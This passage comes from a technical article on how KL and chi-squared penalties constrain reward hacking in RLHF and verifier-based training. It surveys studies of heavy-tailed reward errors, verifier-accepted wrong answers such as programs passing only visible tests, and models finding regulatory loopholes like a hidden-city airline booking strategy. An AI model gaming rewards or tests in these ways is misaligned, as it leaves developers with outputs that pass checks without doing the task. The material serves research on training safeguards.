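To find out which kind of tail reward models have, Kwa and colleagues tested two open ones, a small model based on Pythia 1.4B and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They scored 30,000 strings of 1,024 random tokens, and also had Starling score 16,000 texts of up to 133 tokens written by Llama 2-chat. Starling's rewards for the Llama texts looked roughly normally distributed, as did the smaller model's rewards for random tokens. Starling's rewards for random tokens were ambiguous, because one outlier might indicate a heavy tail but another standard check was consistent with a light one.

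A light-tailed reward suggests light-tailed errors without proving them. And 16,000 samples reveal little about outputs rarer than one in 16,000, which are exactly the ones that matter here. So they also searched directly for strings with high rewards. The best string they found under Starling had a log-probability of −1,339.7 under Llama 2-chat and a reward about 2.57 above that model's average. A policy that used it 1% of the time and otherwise copied Llama 2-chat would have a divergence of

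0.01 × (1,339.7 + log 0.01) = 13.35 nats

and would gain only about 0.026 in average reward.

A likelihood threshold would reject the string, and the KL penalty for using it outweighs the gain in reward. At β = 0.1, the KL divergence of 13.35 nats gives a penalty of 1.3, while the reward rises by only 0.026. With the same divergence, the policy could always give an answer from the top one in 600,000 of the model's own outputs by reward, which would raise the average reward far more. Using the string less often doesn't help, because the gain shrinks along with the penalty.

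How well this protection works depends on β, though. The KL penalty cancels the string's reward gain at a β of about 0.0019, and Yoon and colleagues trained with 0.001, although on a different reward scale. The search also covered only a tiny fraction of possible strings, so a more extreme one may exist.

These measurements do not explain why the gold reward eventually fell in the curves that Gao and colleagues found, because light-tailed, independent errors would not produce such a fall. Kwa and colleagues think the best explanation is that error and utility are not independent. They also mention two other possible explanations. A better search might find heavy tails in open reward models, or OpenAI's reward models may have had heavy-tailed errors even though the open ones did not.

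### Averaging the ratio instead of its logarithm

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose replacing the KL penalty with one based on the chi-squared divergence. For a single reply it is

χ²(π‖π_ref) = E[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] − 1, with y drawn from π.

KL averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, and chi-squared averages the ratio itself. For the policy that emits one string with probability α and otherwise samples from the reference model, chi-squared is about α²/q, where q is the string's probability under the reference model. The table compares the two divergences when q is one in a million.

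| Share of outputs, α | KL divergence (nats) | Chi-squared divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.06 | 10,000 |
| 1% | 0.082 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 0.0059 | 1 |
| 0.01% | 0.00036 | 0.01 |

Chi-squared also becomes small when the string is rare enough, but only once α is below √q, which is 0.1% here. For the gibberish string with a share of 1%, chi-squared is about 10^578, while the KL divergence is 13.35 nats. In the heavy-tailed example with q_t = 1/t³, raising the threshold from 100 to 10,000 increases chi-squared from 10,000 to 1,000,000 but reduces the KL divergence from 1.06 to 0.020 nats.

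The ratio matters because it determines how far a reward model's accuracy carries over from the reference model's outputs to the policy's, as Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, emphasize. If e(y) is the reward model's error on output y, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

average of |e| under π ≤ √(1 + χ²) × (root-mean-square error under π_ref).

Suppose a reward model is perfect except that it overrates one string by 100, and the reference model produces that string with a probability of one in a million. The reward model's root-mean-square error on the reference model's outputs is 0.1, which a developer might well accept. A policy that emits the string 1% of the time has an average error of 1. Chi-squared is 100, so the inequality bounds the average error at 1.005, just above the actual value. The KL divergence is only 0.08 nats, so at β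 = 0.1 the penalty is 0.008, while the false gain in reward is 1.

A chi-squared penalty comes closer to working as a novelty detector. If we know the reward model's error on familiar text, the chi-squared divergence limits its error on the policy's text, whereas a small KL divergence does not guarantee such a limit.

### A guarantee based on correlation

Laidlaw and colleagues consider a proxy reward reasonable if it is positively correlated with the true reward over the states and actions that a base policy visits. They call such a proxy r-correlated, where r is the correlation. The base policy corresponds to the reference model. They define reward hacking as optimizing the proxy and ending with less true reward than the base policy gets.

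Measure both gains over the base policy in standard deviations of the respective reward under that policy. Their theorem is

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) χ²)].

To derive it, we subtract r times the standardized true reward from the standardized proxy. The remainder is uncorrelated with the true reward under the base policy and has variance 1 − r². By the same Cauchy–Schwarz argument, changing the policy can raise the remainder's average by at most √((1 − r²) χ²). Any proxy gain beyond that must come from an increase in the true reward.

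With r = 0.8, a policy with a chi-squared divergence of 1 and a proxy gain of 0.9 has a true gain of at least 0.375. If the policy emits a one-in-a-million string 1% of the time, chi-squared is 100, and the theorem guarantees a true gain only if the proxy gain exceeds 6 standard deviations. To produce that gain, the string would have to score 600 standard deviations above average. It would then supply 36% of the proxy's variance under the base policy by itself, so the correlation of 0.8 would already reflect the string's true reward.

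The guarantee protects against ending up worse than the base policy only if a developer can push the right-hand side above zero. For every r between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct cases where a better policy exists but the right-hand side never exceeds zero. Setting the penalty's weight also requires knowing r, which depends on the unknown true reward. A developer can roughly estimate r from the reward model's error on held-out labels, since a mean squared error of at most a fraction ε of the true reward's variance implies a correlation of at least 1 − ε.

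For language models, the bigger limit is that chi-squared is so large. It is at least e^KL − 1, so a policy with a KL divergence of 10 nats has a chi-squared divergence of at least 22,000. Even with a correlation of 0.95, the proxy gain would have to exceed 46 standard deviations for the theorem to be informative. The theorem therefore helps only with policies that stay much closer to the reference model than RLHF policies usually do. Large chi-squared values also make false alarms worse. The good policy that Xu, Kang and colleagues trained at 114 nats has a chi-squared above 10^49.

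### What a chi-squared penalty does to the optimal policy

If rewards lie between 0 and R, the optimal policy under a KL penalty can multiply an output's probability by up to about exp(R/β). Huang and colleagues show that adding a chi-squared term reduces this limit to 1 + R/β, up to a constant factor. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the limits are about 22,000 and 11. A one-in-a-million string could make up about 2% of outputs under the KL penalty alone, but only about one in 90,000 with the chi-squared term.

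Their method slightly changes direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO scores an output by log z, where z = π/π_ref, and they use z + log z instead. They keep the logarithm because a pure chi-squared penalty can set an output's probability to exactly zero, which breaks the derivation.

They prove that with n comparisons of the reference model's outputs, the trained policy falls short of any other policy π′ by at most an amount proportional to

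√((1 + χ²(π′‖π_ref)) / n).

The policy is therefore competitive with every alternative that the data cover well. The number of comparisons that standard DPO needs grows with how poorly the data cover the worst-covered policy that training could produce, even if a good policy lies close to the reference model. The proof assumes that human choices follow the logistic model used to fit reward models and that the language model can represent the optimal policy. The constant in the bound also grows exponentially with the range of the rewards.

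Chi-squared divergence does not limit the gain in proxy reward for every heavy tail. By Cauchy–Schwarz, the gain is at most √χ² times the standard deviation of the proxy reward, so the bound is useful only if that standard deviation is finite. If q_t fell as slowly as 1/t^1.5, the standard deviation would be infinite, and the policies in the proof would also have a vanishing chi-squared divergence.

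In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) study milder heavy tails, where q_t shrinks at least as fast as exp(−t^a) for some a > 0. They use Rényi divergences, a family indexed by an order. The KL divergence is the limit at order 1, order 2 is log(1 + χ²), and infinite order is the largest log-ratio of any output. They prove that, for these rewards, a cap on a Rényi divergence of order above 1 keeps the average reward finite, which a cap on KL does not. In their experiments, higher orders also kept the proxy reward closer to the gold reward than KL did, both with artificially heavy-tailed rewards and with strings chosen to attack the reward model.

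### Likely actions and unlikely states

The other change that Laidlaw and colleagues propose is for the penalty to compare the two policies' occupancy measures, which describe how often each policy visits each combination of state and action over time. The usual penalty compares the policies' choices of action in each situation.

In one of their examples, a learned policy controls a few of the cars merging onto a highway in a traffic simulator. The true reward is higher when commutes are shorter, and the proxy is the average speed of all cars. The two are correlated under human-like driving, but a policy trained on the proxy alone stops a car on the on-ramp permanently. The cars behind it wait forever, but highway traffic flows without interruption, so the average speed rises.

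Stopping on a ramp for a moment is normal. Suppose a human-like driver who has stopped stays put at each time step with probability 0.9, while the trained policy always stays put. The log-ratio is then 0.105 nats at every step, so the per-step average is the same no matter how long the car waits. But the human-like driver would still be waiting after 100 steps only about once in 38,000 stops, so a comparison of visited states would give that state a large ratio.

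Summing the action divergences instead of averaging them would narrow the gap. The total after 100 steps is 10.5 nats, and in a shared environment the total over an episode is never less than the KL divergence between the distributions of states the two policies reach. Part of the weakness therefore comes from averaging over time, as it did with the silent teacher in longer episodes. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for any fixed way of scaling an averaged action penalty, there is an environment where a policy improves the penalized proxy but does worse than the base policy.

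State frequencies have no simple formula, so a classifier is trained to tell the trained policy's states and actions from the base policy's. Its output estimates the log-ratio of the two policies' frequencies.

### The experiments

Laidlaw and colleagues compared the penalties in five settings: traffic, lockdown policy in a simulated pandemic, insulin doses for simulated diabetes patients, a small grid where a robot waters tomatoes, and RLHF. The table gives the median true reward over five runs with the best coefficient for each penalty. Higher is better, and the traffic and insulin figures are in thousands.

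| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Insulin | Tomatoes | RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 | 16.37 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 | 9.16 |
| KL, actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 | 16.81 |
| Chi-squared, actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 | 16.94 |
| KL, states and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | 6.86 | – |
| Chi-squared, states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 | – |

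Comparing states made the largest difference for insulin. The proxy there prioritizes saving money on insulin, so a policy can give slightly less insulin at every step, stay close to the base policy's actions, and still let glucose drift far outside the healthy range. Policies trained with action penalties did no better than the base policy, while those trained with state-and-action penalties achieved most of the gain available from training on the true reward (−43.4).

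In the traffic simulator, by contrast, an ordinary KL penalty on actions prevented the blockade once its coefficient was high enough. Except in the tomato grid, switching from KL to chi-squared mattered less than penalizing states instead of actions. The researchers chose each coefficient by the true reward it produced, so a developer who can't measure the true reward might do worse than the table shows.

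For RLHF, they trained a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia policy against a 70-million-parameter proxy, with an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. The best chi-squared and KL results were close, but chi-squared worked over a much wider range of coefficients. It beat the starting policy's median at every coefficient they tried from 0.0008 to 0.08, while KL did so only at 0.025 and 0.08.

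GPT-4o-mini also compared the best policies' answers with the starting policy's. Across the five runs, the median win rate was 52.8% for chi-squared (range 52.0% to 54.0%) and 51.5% for KL (range 11.9% to 53.8%). The 11.9% came from a KL run that hacked the reward. One bad run in five suggests, but only weakly, that KL is less reliable.

Chi-squared is also hard to estimate, since a few extreme ratios can dominate the average. Outside RLHF, Laidlaw and colleagues capped the penalty on any single state and action, and dropped the most extreme 1% of values at each end when estimating the divergence. Without the cap, training failed with numerical errors. So in these settings they penalized the rarest departures less than the formula specifies.

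### Single replies and agents

When a language model writes one reply to a prompt, the state is the text so far. Only one sequence of tokens leads to any given text, so the state already records every action. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that comparing states then gives the same divergence as comparing actions, so the RLHF column has no separate results for states.

The distinction matters when a model acts over several turns or uses tools, because the environment responds in ways the model does not control and many different sequences of actions can lead to the same state. An agent that makes ordinary choices at each step could still reach a state the reference model almost never reaches. Conversely, an agent that phrases its commands differently but leaves the same files behind has a large action divergence and perhaps no divergence in the states that matter.

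To compare states, a developer has to decide what counts as one. If the state includes the full transcript, every sequence of actions leads to a different state, and the penalty would again depend on the agent's phrasing. A summary, such as the contents of the files, avoids this but can leave out the change that matters. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two kinds of penalty to diverge for language-model agents, but they tested state-based penalties only in simulators, where the state was a modest list of measurements.

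## Reward hacks that the reference model already produces

An output can be bad without being novel. If the reference model already takes some shortcut in one answer out of twenty, even a perfect novelty detector would classify the shortcut as normal. A KL penalty penalizes the policy only for taking the shortcut more often, and the penalty can be very small. When the reward has only two values, the optimal policy increases the probability of successful shortcuts and correct answers by the same factor.

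### Rewards from a program

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program called a verifier replaces the reward model. It might compare the final number in a solution with a stored answer, or run code against a set of tests. It gives a reward of 1 if it accepts the output and 0 otherwise. Developers use RLVR mainly to train reasoning models, which write out a chain of steps before they answer.

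The usual argument for a novelty check is weaker for verifiable rewards, because a program that compares two numbers has no training distribution. RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* describes these rewards as much less prone to overoptimization than reward models. But verifiers also make mistakes. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) mentions test suites that accept programs which pass only the visible tests, and checkers that accept a correct final answer reached by invalid reasoning. Below, "hack" means a wrong output that the verifier accepts.

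### The share of accepted answers that are hacks

Li and colleagues start from a proposition that they label as already known. For a prompt x, let A be the set of outputs the verifier accepts and H the hacks among them. Every output in A has a reward of 1, so the formula for the optimal policy, π_ref exp(r/β) / Z(x), gives

π*(H|x) = e^(1/β) π_ref(H|x) / Z(x)

π*(A|x) = e^(1/β) π_ref(A|x) / Z(x)

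and dividing the first line by the second gives

π*(H|x) / π*(A|x) = π_ref(H|x) / π_ref(A|x).

Training to the optimum moves probability from rejected outputs to accepted ones without changing the relative probabilities of the accepted outputs. The share of accepted answers that are hacks is therefore the same as in the reference model, whatever the value of β.

Suppose the reference model answers a prompt correctly 20% of the time, hacks 5% of the time and gives a rejected answer the other 75%. The table shows the optimal policy at several values of β.

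| β | Correct | Hacks | Rejected | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 5% | 75% | 0 |
| 1 | 38.0% | 9.5% | 52.5% | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 56.9% | 14.2% | 28.9% | 0.47 |
| 0.3 | 72.3% | 18.1% | 9.7% | 0.96 |
| 0.1 | 80.0% | 20.0% | 0.01% | 1.38 |
| Approaching 0 | 80% | 20% | 0% | 1.39 |

Hacks stay at one in five accepted answers, but their share of all answers quadruples, from 5% to 20%. The divergence never exceeds log(1/0.25), or 1.39 nats, because the reference model already gives accepted answers a total probability of 25%. Correct answers and hacks have the same log-ratio in every row.

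Removing the hacks would cost more. Here are three policies that the verifier accepts every time, each of which keeps the reference model's proportions within the groups it uses:

| Policy | KL divergence (nats) | Penalty at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers and hacks, 4 to 1 | 1.39 | 0.139 |
| Correct answers only | 1.61 | 0.161 |
| Hacks only | 3.00 | 0.300 |

The KL penalty discourages a policy from hacking all the time, but also from giving up hacks, because either change moves the proportion of hacks away from the reference model's. The verifier doesn't reward the policy for giving them up.

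The proposition holds for each prompt separately, so the share of hacks pooled over prompts can mislead. Suppose the reference model passes an easy prompt 80% of the time and a hard prompt 10% of the time, and hacks make up 10% of the accepted answers to the easy prompt and 50% of those to the hard one. Before training, 14% of all accepted answers are hacks. Once the policy passes both prompts every time, 30% are hacks, although the share for each prompt has not changed. Li and colleagues calculated that this effect alone would raise the pooled share by 5.7 percentage points in their experiment.

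### What shared weights do to hacks

Actual training does not have to preserve these proportions. *SAGE* (Lee, Kang and Hwang, 2026) searched a model's correct solutions to competition mathematics problems for keywords that indicate reasoning styles. After RLVR with a KL penalty, the share that explicitly set up constraints rose from 46% to 60%, while proof by contradiction stayed below 1%. Keywords are a crude measure and the set of solved problems may have changed, but training that only filtered out incorrect solutions would probably not produce so large a shift.

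Li and colleagues looked for the cause in a setting small enough that they could compute every probability exactly. Their model, a Transformer with 101,706 parameters, multiplied two numbers between 2 and 9. Each of the 64 prompts had 100 possible answers, the two-digit strings from 00 to 99. For each prompt, the verifier accepted the correct product and one wrong string. The researchers varied how many prompts shared the same wrong string, from one to all 64, without changing the verifier's overall error rate.

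Before reinforcement learning, the model was right 44% of the time, and the hack fraction (the share of accepted answers that are hacks, averaged over prompts) was about 0.13. The researchers then trained it without a KL penalty. The table shows how much the hack fraction changed. With the filter, the change would be zero. Adam and plain gradient descent are two ways of updating a model's weights, and GRPO estimates the update from sampled answers instead of exact probabilities.

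| Training method | Wrong string accepted on one prompt | Wrong string accepted on all 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Adam, learning rate 0.001 | −0.10 | +0.03 |
| Adam, learning rate 0.003 | −0.10 | +0.60 |
| GRPO | −0.10 | +0.66 |
| Plain gradient descent | −0.08 | +0.87 |

Hacks became rarer when few prompts accepted them and, in most of these settings, far more common when every prompt did. The average in the first row is small, but the final hack fractions in its ten runs ranged from 0.02 to 0.56. At the two highest Adam learning rates, even the string accepted on one prompt became more common, so whether hacking increases or decreases also depends on the size of the training steps.

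The explanation is that all the prompts update the same weights. In a simplified version of the analysis, each prompt pushes the probability of a wrong string up or down by an amount proportional to

(probability of the string on that prompt) × (its reward there − the model's pass rate there).

Suppose the model gives a string a probability of 5% on every prompt and passes half the time. Each prompt that accepts the string contributes +0.025, and each one that rejects it contributes −0.025. If one prompt accepts the string and 63 reject it, the total is −1.55. If all 64 accept it, the total is +1.6. The contributions cancel when the share of prompts that accept the string equals the model's pass rate. The pass rate rises during training, so a hack can become more common early on and rarer later.

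This calculation covers only one of the ways prompts affect one another, and the others turned out to have effects about as large. A more direct test supports the general explanation. When the researchers gave each prompt its own copy of the Transformer, the hack fraction no longer depended on how many prompts accepted the string.

### A penalty that brought hacks back

The researchers also added a KL penalty. When the wrong string was accepted on only one prompt, training without the penalty reduced the hack fraction by 0.104. Raising β to 0.3 shrank that change to 0.000, as the proposition predicts, and accuracy fell from 0.978 to 0.821.

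A hack fraction of 0.13 limits accuracy to about 0.87, so the returning hacks account for roughly two thirds of the lost accuracy. The rest presumably comes from answers the verifier rejects, because a penalty this strong keeps the policy producing some of them. In the invented example, rejected answers still make up 9.7% of the output at β = 0.3.

Li and colleagues conclude that a KL penalty helps only when the reference model's mixture of accepted answers is better than the one training would otherwise reach. That should be true at the higher learning rate for a string that is accepted on every prompt, since the hack fraction rose by 0.60 in that setting. However, they compared β values only at the lower rate, so they did not test the penalty where it should have helped most.

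Correcting the verifier may work better. In another experiment, the verifier accepted two wrong strings for every prompt, one shared by all 64 prompts and one unique to that prompt. The researchers removed either the shared string or all the unique ones, and each option eliminated the same number of errors. Accuracy was 0.987 with the shared string removed and 0.909 with the unique ones removed. At the higher learning rate, the gap grew to 38 percentage points.

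These results come from a tiny model, and Li and colleagues added the hacks themselves, in 3% of its earlier training target. A shared mistake was also the same two-digit string each time, whereas a language model might word one mistake in many ways. The studies of larger models that they review disagree with each other. Chuyifei Zhang's comparison of leaky and corrected test suites suggests that a trained model's wrong programs are ones its base model already wrote, while Khalifa and others found that training amplified hacking after a small amount of it had entered the earlier training data. Li and colleagues suggest that the hacks in the first study worked on single tasks and those in the second worked across all tasks, but they have not tested this.

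### Loopholes in real rules

Laws and contracts can also reward behavior their drafters did not want. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, built 72 simulated rule systems, 32 of them based on real regulations whose loopholes had since been closed. They removed the fixes and trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weight language model, to write strategies that score well under the older rules, using a prompt that did not ask for loopholes.

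A second model, Gemini 3 Flash, translated each strategy into actions from a hidden list, simulated the consequences and computed a score. When a strategy exploited a loophole, the system wrote a new rule against it and added the rule to the next prompt. The main measure was recall, the share of historically fixed loopholes that at least one strategy exploited. Gemini also judged whether a strategy matched a loophole, and agreed with human annotators on 93 of 100 cases.

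Reinforcement learning reached 61% recall on the historical rules. Sampling the same number of strategies from the untrained model reached 54%, so the reference model could already produce many of these loopholes. For airline tickets, one trained policy recommended booking a cheaper flight that continues past the real destination, getting off at the stopover and taking only hand luggage. This advice matched nine of the ten historical fixes. It used ordinary travel vocabulary, and a novelty detector would not flag the wording or the idea as unusual.

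Liu and colleagues tested a KL penalty on three of the historical systems, which covered share trading by company insiders, international tax and bankruptcy. Average recall was 0.70 without the penalty and ranged from 0.67 to 0.73, with no trend, at five values of β from 0.001 to 0.5. Recall in each system moved in steps of 0.1, so a difference of 0.03 in the average is one step in one system. Of the defenses they tried, sampling at a temperature of 0.3 had the largest effect, but recall was still 0.57.

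The result fits the proposition but is a weak test of the penalty. A loophole counts toward recall even if only one strategy used it, so a penalty that made exploits much rarer could leave recall unchanged. The runs also lasted only ten rounds, which may have been too few for the policy to move far from the reference model.

### Recipes that dropped the penalty

Many developers of reasoning models have removed the KL penalty. Lee and colleagues list DAPO, a 2025 recipe, among the methods that omit it. According to RLHF Book, the team behind GLM-5 dropped it "to accelerate RL improvement", and the recipes for Kimi K2 through Kimi K3 use neither a penalty nor a reference model.

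This is partly because the penalty treats good answers the same way it treats hacks. If the reference model solves a problem by a routine method 19.9% of the time and by a more original one 0.1% of the time, the optimal policy keeps the odds at 199 to 1. Lee and colleagues argue that this is why the penalty holds back exploration. They propose keeping the penalty but changing the reference distribution to give more weight to points where the model is uncertain how to continue.

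Their comparison gives only slight support for keeping the usual penalty. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and tested it on three sets of mathematics problems. Without the penalty, the training reward was higher, but the average accuracy of a single answer was 25.8% rather than 26.6%, and the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts was 70.1% rather than 71.4%. They interpret this as severe overfitting to the reward, but the differences in test results are small compared with the variation between runs.

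Other developers found that training without the penalty was unstable. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that runs easily collapsed without it, and that a β of 0.0001 was enough to prevent this. *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trained a small Gemma 4 model to write database queries, found that without the penalty, the policy's entropy fell early and its accuracy stopped improving. Accuracy and entropy stayed higher for longer when β started at 0.005, dropped to 0.001 after 40 steps and was removed after 80.

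Penalties this small can hardly work as novelty checks. At a β of 0.0001, a divergence of 100 nats lowers the reward by 0.01, while one accepted answer adds 1. The penalty on unfamiliar text was probably not what steadied the training.

### Drift from the sampling distribution

By 2026 developers were adding regularization again, but they compared the policy with something different. Training an agent that uses tools involves long episodes, which developers usually generate with separate software that runs faster than the training code. This software and the training code can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token, and the policy may also have changed since the episode began. The policy's updates then rely on text from a distribution that differs from its own.

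*Tmax* (2026), a recipe for agents that work in a computer's command line, uses a method called DPPO to limit this mismatch. DPPO ignores a token during an update if its probabilities in the two systems differ too much. It measures the gap by a two-outcome version of total variation distance:

|π_train(y_t|h_t) − π_sample(y_t|h_t)|.

For rare tokens, the difference in probability is a more stable measure than the ratio. If a token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.001, the difference is only 0.0009, but the ratio is 10. If it falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the difference is 0.3 and the ratio is 0.67. RLHF Book describes similar methods in the recipes for GLM-5 and Kimi.

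The lecture also reports that the Tmax team tried a small KL penalty. It made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final recipe uses a β of zero. Instability increased in episodes with more than ten agent turns and was absent in those with fewer than five, which suggests that the mismatch was the more pressing problem. *Tmax* itself reports that with less infrastructure noise, a run that would otherwise collapse at 300 steps could train smoothly to 1,000.

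These methods do not replace the novelty check, because the sampling distribution comes from a recent version of the policy. Small steps can still add up to a large departure from the original model, as they can when developers keep resetting the reference model.

Tmax dealt with hacks by improving its tasks. A language model reviewed them and judged that 10.9% leaked the answer in files the agent could see at the start. A model then repaired the faulty tasks, and training on the repaired set raised the score on one command-line benchmark from 59.8 to 65.6. Tmax attributes the gain to fewer opportunities for shortcuts.

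### Language and readability

A verifier that checks only the final answer does not reward a policy for keeping its reasoning readable, or even in the language of the question. A KL penalty might help, since it has always served to keep text coherent as well as to guard against reward errors. The evidence is limited. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a paper on reasoning in Greek, cites earlier work in which GRPO-style training made models drift back to their dominant language. In one small model, rewarding accuracy alone reduced language consistency to zero, and adding a reward for consistency restored it with no loss of accuracy.

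None of these findings isolates the effect of the KL penalty. The calculation for hacks suggests that the effect could be small wherever the reference model already switches languages. If the reference model reasons in English on 10% of Greek questions, a policy that always does so can have a divergence as low as 2.3 nats. At a β of 0.001, the penalty is then 0.0023, so even a slight gain in accuracy from reasoning in English would outweigh it. A reward for language consistency penalizes the switch directly, however common it was before training.

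### Training without the check

Without the KL penalty, the training objective no longer includes the reference model. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that this can lead to catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses abilities it had before. The policy may not move far, because reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs tends to find solutions close to where it started. But an unfamiliar output now gets the same reward as a familiar one if the verifier accepts both.

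Developers can still measure the divergence without penalizing it. RLHF Book shows a training run of OLMo 2 7B with β at zero, where the logged divergence rose and then fluctuated while the reward kept rising. According to the lecture, a very large value usually means a bug or a broken model. Such a log would be much less useful for detecting familiar hacks, since the rise from 5% to 20% in the invented example would appear as only 1.39 nats.
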